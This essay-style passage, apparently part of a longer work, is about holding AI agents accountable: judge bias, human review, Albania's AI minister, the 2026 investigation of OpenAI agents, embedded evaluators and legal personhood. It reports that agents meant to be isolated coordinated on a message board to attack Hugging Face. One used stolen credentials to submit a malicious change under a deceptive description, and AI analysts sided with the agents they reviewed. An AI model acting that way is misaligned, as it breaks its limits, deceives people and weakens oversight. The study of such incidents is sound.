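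Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that takes accuracy into account. It builds on error consistency, an older measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance. For example, the correlated reviewers from the earlier calculation both catch 86.4 per cent of the faults and both miss 6.4 per cent, so they match on 92.8 per cent. By chance, they would match on 82 per cent. Their agreement exceeds chance by 10.8 points out of a possible 18, so their error consistency is 10.8/18, which is again 0.6. Goel and colleagues refined error consistency by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by including each model's confidence.

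The researchers then tested whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured similarity from multiple-choice versions of the same questions. On average, the correlation between a judge's scores and the models' similarity to it was .84. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51 per cent right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

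Part of the .84 correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy left correlations between .35 and .65, depending on the judge, so the bias was real but smaller than .84 suggests. Excluding a model from marking its own work therefore isn't enough, because a similar model may mark it just as leniently.

Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy. If so, the best available reviewer for a capable agent may also be among the most likely to share its errors. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study all date from 2024, and exam questions differ a good deal from benefit claims. The office could measure the overlap in errors directly by planting a few hundred faulty refusals among real ones and counting how many both the agent's model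 and the proposed reviewer miss.

### Why some laws require a human

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

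Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it.

One reason to require a human reviewer is that a person is likely to make different mistakes from a machine. She may also learn something that isn't in the file, for example that the claimant was in hospital, and somebody can ask her afterwards why she agreed with the refusal. But neither law can make her independent just by requiring a human. If the office pays her by the number of refusals she confirms, she isn't independent of its power or its interests.

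If she defers to the software, she may not be independent of its errors either. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Even experts who know the danger can end up deferring to AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe using AI agents as assistants to investigate misconduct by OpenAI's agents. The assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers tried to check it but write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice". One assistant left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

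This is one case, not an experiment, and they deferred because there was too much to read, not because they trusted the assistants. But an official who has to confirm 200 refusals a day is in a similar position, with less expertise and probably less suspicion. If she signs a random 60 per cent of them without reading them and reads the rest as carefully as the software does, she is doing the same as the copying reviewer in the calculation. The office can truthfully say that a human reviewed every case, but she and the software will together miss 6.4 per cent of the faults.

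The two people who must confirm a facial match have the same weakness if both begin with the machine's answer on the screen. It would be safer for each to examine the photographs before seeing the match or the other's opinion. The benefit office could likewise have its official decide a sample of claims from the file alone, then compare her decisions with the agent's. It could also plant errors to find out how often she signs without reading, but it would have to give her enough time to read.

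### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that he promised Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, and would make tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

The promise is more reasonable than it may sound, because a human official who chooses between bidders can take bribes, owe a favour or fear for his family, and Diella has no bank account or family. Alfapress' summary of *New York Times* reporting quotes Rama describing Albania as "a country where we are all related". In such a country it is hard to find a procurement official with no personal interest in any bid.

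Diella does not, however, decide where its data come from, who may change its instructions or when it runs. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though as of August 2026 no one had been indicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no evidence that anyone tampered with Diella.

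Even so, the case shows that an incorruptible evaluator may offer little protection. Anyone who controlled Diella's instructions could tell it to give more weight to a qualification that only one bidder had, and Diella would apply that rigged rule consistently to every bid. Rigging bids through a corrupt human minister would at least require a new bribe each time, and the minister might confess.

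Much of the alleged scheme also happened outside bid evaluation. According to a Tirana Times report on the prosecutors' statement, the suspects used violence and intimidation to make competing companies withdraw their appeals. IntelliNews adds that prosecutors suspect a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death for the same purpose. If that is true, scoring the bids with an impartial system would have changed little, because the companies able to expose a rigged result were too frightened to complain.

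Diella's work is more modest than its title. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helps citizens apply for government services online, and Alfapress reports that it has replaced an old system of bribes for documents and appointments. Software can reduce corruption by removing an official from a routine transaction. Judging tenders is a different task, and IntelliNews reports that the government still hasn't fully explained how Diella will oversee them.

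The government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. That would help if the auditor could see the instructions and every change to them, and didn't depend on AKSHI for access. Someone also has to answer for what the audit finds. The actor whose face and voice the government used for Diella took the matter to court, and according to DW, she named the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama as defendants, but not Diella.

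### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate what the agents had done and why: Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

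OpenAI controlled much of the investigation. It agreed to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI added the other. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model in the incident, and OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too.

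OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then extended the invitation twice, to six days in all, after they pointed out gaps in their evidence. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion, so they would have seen little of any misconduct that the search missed. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for use of the message board. They then took 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board.

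OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only 30 verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, though the researchers' private report had more than 100. Readers can't see what was removed, but Wijk and colleagues gave them some protection by stating on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

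METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. Its interest in future access may matter more. Wijk and colleagues write that they were aware their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. But an investigator who needs an invitation for the next case has a reason to be gentle in this one. A tribunal reviewing a benefit office's decision doesn't have this problem, because the office can't decline to appear.

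The investigation was weakest on independence from errors. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the researchers gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk, METR's chief scientist, calling the AI analysis "very credulous".

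In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the incident, it made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since other agents on the message board had approved it.

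Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also point out that without AI assistance they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had. A model from another company might have been less inclined to see things from the agents' point of view, though evidence from Kim and Goel suggests that changing models would not have removed the problem.

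### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. A company controls its models, an internal team tests whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator tests them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

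Separate layers of review are useful only to the extent that their errors differ. If the internal team and the external auditor use the same tests, both will miss any fault those tests can't detect. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The lack of a common method may help, because auditors who design their own tests are less likely to miss the same faults. But it also lets a company choose an undemanding auditor, and the companies will meet to set the standards.

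The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the board committee, but nothing in the accord penalises a company whose committee ignores the report. In Bovens's terms, the auditor can question the company and judge it, but any consequences depend on the company itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

External evaluators had complained about poor access long before the accord. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their evaluations less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

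In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea for OpenAI. Such an evaluator would work inside a company for months and could follow how it trains a model, instead of testing only the finished product.

Anthropic began in October with METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, without revealing the redacted information.

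METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level, so Anthropic could in principle keep its embarrassing findings private.

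Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The company compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its power, because regulators don't need a bank's consent to send examiners, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

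Anthropic's choice of Accenture is harder to reconcile with its condition on financial independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly for its evaluations, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but if it wrote a harsh report, it could lose the joint business as well as the evaluation fee.

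On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will help debug models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which may be valuable but is closer to consulting than to review.

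Altman had promised "employee level" access, and critics say the programme falls short. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

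Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz is more favourable in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He considers the four organisations credible and the work worthwhile, but agrees that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting the less demanding White House accord.

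Access to staff matters because employees know which problems the official documents leave out. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even an evaluator working on site can learn little from employees who think they could be fired for talking to it.

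Evaluators can still find real faults under these conditions. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had a strong interest in learning about these because agents could have exploited them. A company has less reason to welcome a finding that it should delay a profitable model, and no published result yet shows how the embedded evaluators will fare if they reach such a finding.

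A government can investigate a company without an invitation. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses whether or not they are on an approved list. But the court will probably need experts to interpret the evidence, and many of the best-qualified people work for the companies or hope to be invited back.

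## Capacities supplied by law

California could sue OpenAI because the law treats a company as a person. OpenAI has no body or feelings, but it has a registered name that stays the same when employees leave, money a court can take, records a court can demand, and officers who have to answer questions. The law supplied all of these, so perhaps it could supply them to an AI agent too.

Even punishing companies met resistance. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railway's conviction for paying illegal rebates to sugar shippers, although the railway objected that the punishment would fall on innocent shareholders. *How to Count AIs* explains that the law holds companies liable, even when nobody can find the guilty employee, partly to make them supervise their staff.

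### List's comparison

The philosopher Christian List compared companies with AI systems in his 2021 article *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, set out his minimal conditions for being an agent. An agent has some states that represent how things are and others that work as goals, and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals based on what it represents. The conditions don't include experience. A company meets these conditions through its reports, plans and staff. The benefit office's agent meets them by reading a file and issuing a decision that closes the claim.

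An agent in this sense isn't necessarily responsible for what it does. Altehenger and Menges point out that toddlers and many animals also meet the conditions. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Philip Pettit also required a responsible agent to face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and control which one it takes. A company can meet these requirements through its procedures, for example when a board reads a safety report and votes to delay a product. List tentatively concluded that suitably designed AI systems might meet them too.

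List was mainly concerned with systems that act freely in open surroundings or make decisions with serious consequences. A driverless car raises new problems that a robotic floor cleaner doesn't. He suggested backing such a system's responsibility with assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. According to Da Silva's *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* (2024), List's second-best solution for systems that can't be responsible was to require someone else to accept strict liability (liability without fault) for the harm they cause. A regulator could adopt this solution without deciding whether an AI system is a moral agent.

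Altehenger and Menges object that List's account covers payment but leaves out blame. They think people have at least some reason to blame AI systems, because blame can change how its target behaves. They doubt that blame could give an AI system what it deserves, since that would require harming the system. Similarly, customers can shame a company into changing a policy without causing it emotional pain.

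### The people inside a company

A critic can reply that companies are accountable only because they consist of people. Directors can feel ashamed of what the company did, shareholders can replace them, and a judge can send them to jail. In the New York Central case, the trial court convicted the railway's assistant traffic manager along with the railway.

The strength of this objection depends on what the people contribute. A company can replace a bad manager more easily if the manager is software, but it is harder to find a substitute for jail. A human manager who cuts corners may collect a bonus and leave before the company is fined. Shareholders then pay for a decision they didn't make, whereas the threat of jail applies to the person who made it. Fines also can't deter a company that has too little to lose, a problem the legal scholar John Coffee called the "deterrence trap" in 1981.

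A director might stop a lawful but cruel policy because she couldn't face the people it hurt. The law can register an AI agent and make it hold money, but it can't make the agent care about claimants. People inside a company can also explain its decisions under oath, and they can be jailed for lying. An AI manager could testify, but a court would have to check its testimony against logs and reruns of the system.

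So the comparison with companies works well for continuity and stakes, less well for explanation, and badly for care. The main proposals for AI agents mostly concern continuity and stakes.

### Capital and insurance

The simplest proposal is the "digital peculium" in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, which would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it can operate. Its operator would put money into an account or buy a policy, and a registrar would record this under the agent's identifier, so that anyone about to deal with the agent could check. If the agent caused damage, a court could pay the victim from the fund. The agent could also lose its right to operate, because the registrar could cancel its registration, and law-abiding services, including the companies that provide the underlying models, would then refuse to deal with it.

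The Roman slave's fund is a mixed precedent because it protected owners, by capping their liability at the fund's value, as well as the people who traded with their slaves. A slave might also hope to buy his freedom with the money, which gave him his own reason to look after it. An AI agent has such a reason only if it needs the money for its goals. Otherwise the fund pays victims but doesn't influence the agent.

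Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance per year of causing $500,000 of damage. If each had to hold enough capital to cover the damage, the owners would tie up $500 million, although the expected damage is only $5 million a year. If the agents' accidents are independent, the owners could instead buy insurance, and an annual premium somewhat above $5,000 per agent could cover the claims and the insurer's costs.

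But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model, one fault could make 100 of them cause damage in the same week. The insurer would owe $50 million, about ten times what it collects in a year. It would need large reserves or insurance of its own, and it might refuse to cover agents that share a model.

Insurance also leaves the insured party with less to lose from an accident. An agent that caused $500,000 in damage might lose only a small deductible. The insurer could restore some of the incentive to avoid accidents by raising the premium after each one, as car insurers do. But this works only if the insurer can connect the agent with its record, and an agent that escaped its old identity by copying itself could apply for cover as a beginner.

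*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also describes an alternative in which an agent may operate only under a supervisor that has agreed to monitor it. If the agent causes harm, the supervisor faces a milder sanction, such as extra checks on its own work. This would help when the agent has nothing to lose but its supervisor does. But a supervisor that expects to share the penalty also has a reason to hide the harm.

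### The algorithmic corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes companies that AI agents would run. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib call such a company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Identifiable humans would have to own it, and a public register would disclose who they were. A sale would take effect only once the register showed the new owner. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

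The owner would give an AI manager a private key, a secret code that lets its holder sign documents in a way others can check but can't forge. With the key, the manager could spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts, and issue more limited permissions to other agents. In the article's example, a copy of Claude that manages "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291" lets one of its copies look at a home network's settings but not change them, and lets another spend up to $100. A bank would check each signature against the register, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine.

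The law would treat an action carrying a valid certificate as the A-corp's. The A-corp couldn't escape liability by saying that a subordinate had exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't recognise the subordinate as a separate party. Investigators could trace a harmful action back through the permissions to the main key and the owner, which would supply thin identity.

According to the article, thick identity should follow from the AI managers' own interests. Almost any goal requires money, and an AI agent can't run without computing power. If the A-corp owns both, a manager that wants to achieve anything has a reason to avoid fines and to keep the key away from agents that would waste the assets. For example, a Claude instance booking a flight to Istanbul wouldn't give full control to one booking a flight to Copenhagen. It might let the other instance book a car to the airport,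 then extend its permissions as it proved reliable. The A-corp as a whole would come to act as one agent with consistent goals, although nobody had inspected the models to identify those goals.

Some managers will trust the wrong agents, but *How to Count AIs* predicts that competition will leave only the A-corps whose managers chose well. If two agents shared a key but had opposed goals, each would rush to spend the A-corp's money before the other did, and the A-corp would go bankrupt.

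| What a forum needs | Ordinary company | A-corp |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting identity | A registered name and number | A registered number and a digital certificate |
| Something to take | The company's assets | The company's assets, including the computing power its managers run on |
| A record of actions | Minutes, accounts and emails | A signed record of every legally valid action |
| Someone to question | Human directors and officers | AI managers, and human owners who may know little about the decision |

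The A-corp's record would be better than most companies' records, but it would show only who authorised an action, not why. The prediction about competition is untested, because nobody has yet run an economy of A-corps. Competition may take a long time to remove bad A-corps, and some may injure people before they go bankrupt. Competition also rewards whatever keeps an A-corp solvent, so a careless A-corp may do better than a careful one if courts detect few of the harms that A-corps cause.

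### Empty companies, absent owners and rules that move abroad

A-corps would have limited liability by default, so an owner would normally lose only what she had invested. She could put $2,000 into an A-corp, let it run a delivery drone, and leave an injured pedestrian with a claim against an empty account. *How to Count AIs* answers that courts can already make owners pay personally ("pierce the veil") when a company has too little capital or the owners mix its money with their own.

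Courts don't always make an owner pay when his company can't. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case, a pedestrian run over by a taxi claimed $500,000. The owner of the taxi business had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the legal minimum of $10,000 in insurance. The state's highest court held that a company's lack of assets was not enough to make the owner pay, and that if the insurance minimum was too low, the legislature should raise it. An owner of AI agents could copy this arrangement cheaply by putting each agent into its own A-corp with the minimum capital. Registration fees would discourage this, but the size of the capital minimum matters more.

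When the owner is absent, it is also unclear who has something at stake. *How to Count AIs* says in a footnote that the owner may take the money out and close the company if the managers' goals differ from hers. The A-corp's assets influence the AI managers only while she lets them use those assets. If she tops up the account after every fine, they lose nothing. The article suggests that owners might pay AI managers a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money on their own goals, but many owners would be reluctant to fund projects they hadn't chosen.

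The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. He also worries that they would register wherever the rules are weakest. *How to Count AIs* replies that governments could control access to things that A-corps need, such as American customers and computing power. Businesses would have to check an agent's certificate before dealing with it and share its liability if they didn't. This might work well for an agent that wants to sell insurance in Texas, but it would work less well for one that steals money using an open model on its own hardware, because that agent doesn't need honest customers.

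According to the article, A-corps are unlikely to spread far enough voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by a drone didn't choose to deal with it, so she couldn't have insisted on a well-funded one. Some buyers and sellers would also prefer to stay anonymous. Eventually the law would have to require registration, at least for risky activities.

### The operator always answers

The opposite policy gives AI agents no legal status and makes the firm or person that uses them answer for what the agents do. This is simple for an injured person, who only has to know whose agent caused the harm. It also puts the cost on a party that chose to use the agent and often has the money to pay.

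A small Canadian case illustrates the policy. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

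British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, though press reports often attribute it to the airline.

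The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also couldn't explain why Moffatt should have trusted one part of its website more than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages, 36.14 in interest and 125 in tribunal fees.

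If the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was responsible, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot with no money. Giving AI systems a legal status can therefore leave a victim worse off unless they also have assets or the company remains liable. The benefit office could create the same problem by contracting out its decisions to an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank. If the arrears exceeded $5,000, the office could say that the A-corp had made the decisions. A rule that the office always owes the benefits set by statute would prevent this.

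*Moffatt* has limits as a model. It is a small-claims decision that doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that acted by itself. Air Canada lost because it had been careless, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, unless the law made it strictly liable.

The tribunal gave Moffatt damages for careless misinformation rather than holding the airline to a promise. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this kind of difference matters, because a person who makes a statement or a promise entitles the listener to hold them to it. A chatbot's words create no such entitlement, and the paper argues that treating the chatbot as a company's proxy doesn't create one either. For practical purposes, a law could bind a company to whatever its chatbot offers customers, even if the company didn't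 mean it, just as companies are often bound by what their sales staff say without permission.

Even strict liability doesn't help if the operator is dead, abroad or unknown. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that an owner may avoid liability by arguing that she couldn't foresee what her agent would do. That is a good reason for strict liability, which would defeat the argument, but a weaker reason for making the agent a legal person. The case for giving AI agents some legal status is strongest for agents without an owner, since nobody else is available to hold liable.

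### Electronic persons and laws against them

In a February 2017 resolution on civil law and robots, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The resolution also mentioned compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It had no legal force, so it did not create the status of electronic person.

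In 2018, more than 150 experts opposed giving robots legal personality in an open letter, saying that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do. Many critics also feared that manufacturers would use legal personality to shift liability onto their products. In October 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality, and it recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk systems.

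Some American states have forbidden AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, stopping them from owning property or managing companies, and placing responsibility for harm on the people who develop or use them.

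Utah's list of things that can't be persons also includes land, plants, weather and bodies of water. But New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, without claiming that it is conscious. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, the New Zealand law recognises the river as an ancestor of the local Māori, and it helped to reconcile two legal traditions. Both legislatures treated personhood as a status they could give or refuse, whatever the river or the machine is like inside.

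A ban on AI personhood may not stop an AI system from running a company, because the legal person in such an "A-corp" is the company, not the AI. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already control some kinds of company through private agreements. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations whose members govern them by algorithm, though Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human. The Ohio bill deals with management directly, so it would do more to prevent A-corps than the laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah.

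### Responsibility gaps

Matthias's responsibility gap may remain even if the law ensures that someone pays, because the gap concerns moral responsibility. When an ordinary machine causes harm, people blame the operator if the machine worked as specified and the manufacturer if it didn't. If a car's brakes fail because the factory fitted them badly, for example, the driver isn't at fault. But a machine that learns after it leaves the factory may do something that its specification neither required nor ruled out, so people can't use this test to decide whom to blame. Matthias concluded that the usual ways of assigning responsibility then conflict with "our sense of justice".

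Da Silva discusses one of Matthias's examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer. Its programmers did everything they could to keep it from missing cancers, but took much less care to prevent false alarms. As a result, many healthy patients receive a frightening diagnosis. The example seems to weaken Matthias's case, because the programmers chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cancers. Whether or not that choice was right, they can explain it, and so can the hospital that bought the system.

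Königs, whom Da Silva cites, calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". He thinks a gap exists only if nobody is responsible, the machine's autonomy is the reason, and nobody was careless or malicious. Few real cases meet all three conditions. Da Silva replies that small changes to a case can bring the problem back. We can blame a company that made the cancer system, but if scattered enthusiasts each contributed a little to it from their garages, there may be no company to blame, and no individual may have done enough wrong to account for the harm. He also describes shipwrecks and oil spills caused by many small faults, so the problem isn't peculiar to AI.

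Da Silva proposes that someone fills a gap by doing what a fully responsible person would have to do, such as accepting blame, paying compensation or apologising. He would call on a particular person to do this only if the harm is more than trivial and that person's help would serve a purpose of responsibility that nothing else would serve. If a fund has already compensated a patient for a false alarm, no programmer needs to pay her again, though she may still want someone to explain what happened.

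### Taking answerability

Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could volunteer for responsibility she wouldn't otherwise have, by accepting in advance a "blank check" for whatever her autonomous weapons do, including blame and punishment. Kiener (2022) rejects this in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* He argues that blaming her is fair only if she did something wrong, and in that case she deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it. Punishing her regardless of fault would also be unjust for something as serious as killing prisoners, because when she accepted the post she couldn't foresee what the weapons would do.

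Kiener proposes that a person can take on answerability instead. Just as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it, an official could make herself answerable by declaring, before or after the harm, that she will answer. She would then owe the injured person an explanation, but wouldn't become guilty. Not everyone can do this, though. A stranger who offered to answer for the benefit office's refusals would have nothing useful to tell the claimant.

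In 2022 Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, but in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) he argues that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He holds that someone is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. His example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and of the care he took, which may be as short as "I did my best, but I failed". Kiener (2025) develops the example into a book-length account of responsibility.

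Shoemaker disagrees about the driver. He thinks a person answers for the judgements behind an act, and the driver made no bad judgement. The parents want an explanation, and most people would think they were entitled to one, which supports Kiener. But the driver may owe them kindness and information, as a witness might, without being responsible for the death. Kiener would reply that the driver has to justify what he did, not just report what happened as a witness does.

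If the lorry drives itself, many people may be in the driver's position. Kiener mentions software engineers, testers, compliance officers, the designers of the warning screen and the person on board. Each had a duty to guard against accidents, and each may have contributed to this one. Having so many answerable people could be almost as bad for the parents as having none, because each could truthfully say that somebody else knew more. Air Canada's customers don't have this problem because the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A rule like that gives the injured person one party to ask, and that party can get the details from the others.

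### Answering without control

A rule that some human must answer can also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and an operator with little control can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the company that built the system.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver was partly at fault, since police found that she had been streaming a television show on her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's standard emergency braking while the computer drove, and federal investigators criticised the company's safety culture. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, was the only one convicted.

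The benefit office could easily treat an official this way. It might publish her name on every refusal its agent issues, as Schiavi's "human-of-record" rule might suggest, but give her 200 refusals a day and no power to change them. Claimants would then know whom to blame, but this wouldn't help them get their money.

Kiener's distinction between answering and being blamed gives the official some protection, because she could explain what she did and show that she had been careful. But angry claimants and newspapers may not respect the distinction. It would be safer for the law to name her as answerable only if the office gives her access to the file and the agent's logs, enough time to read them, and authority to reverse a refusal or switch the agent off. Otherwise, a senior manager who has all of these should answer instead. In either case, the office should pay the arrears.

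## Functional and phenomenal definitions compared

The official who answers for the agent's refusals is human, so everyone assumes she can feel sorry about them. If she felt nothing, she could still read the file, explain a refusal and reverse it. Some philosophers would say that neither she nor an unconscious machine could be truly accountable, because accountability requires consciousness. Others think an agent can act for moral reasons, and answer for what it does, without feeling anything.

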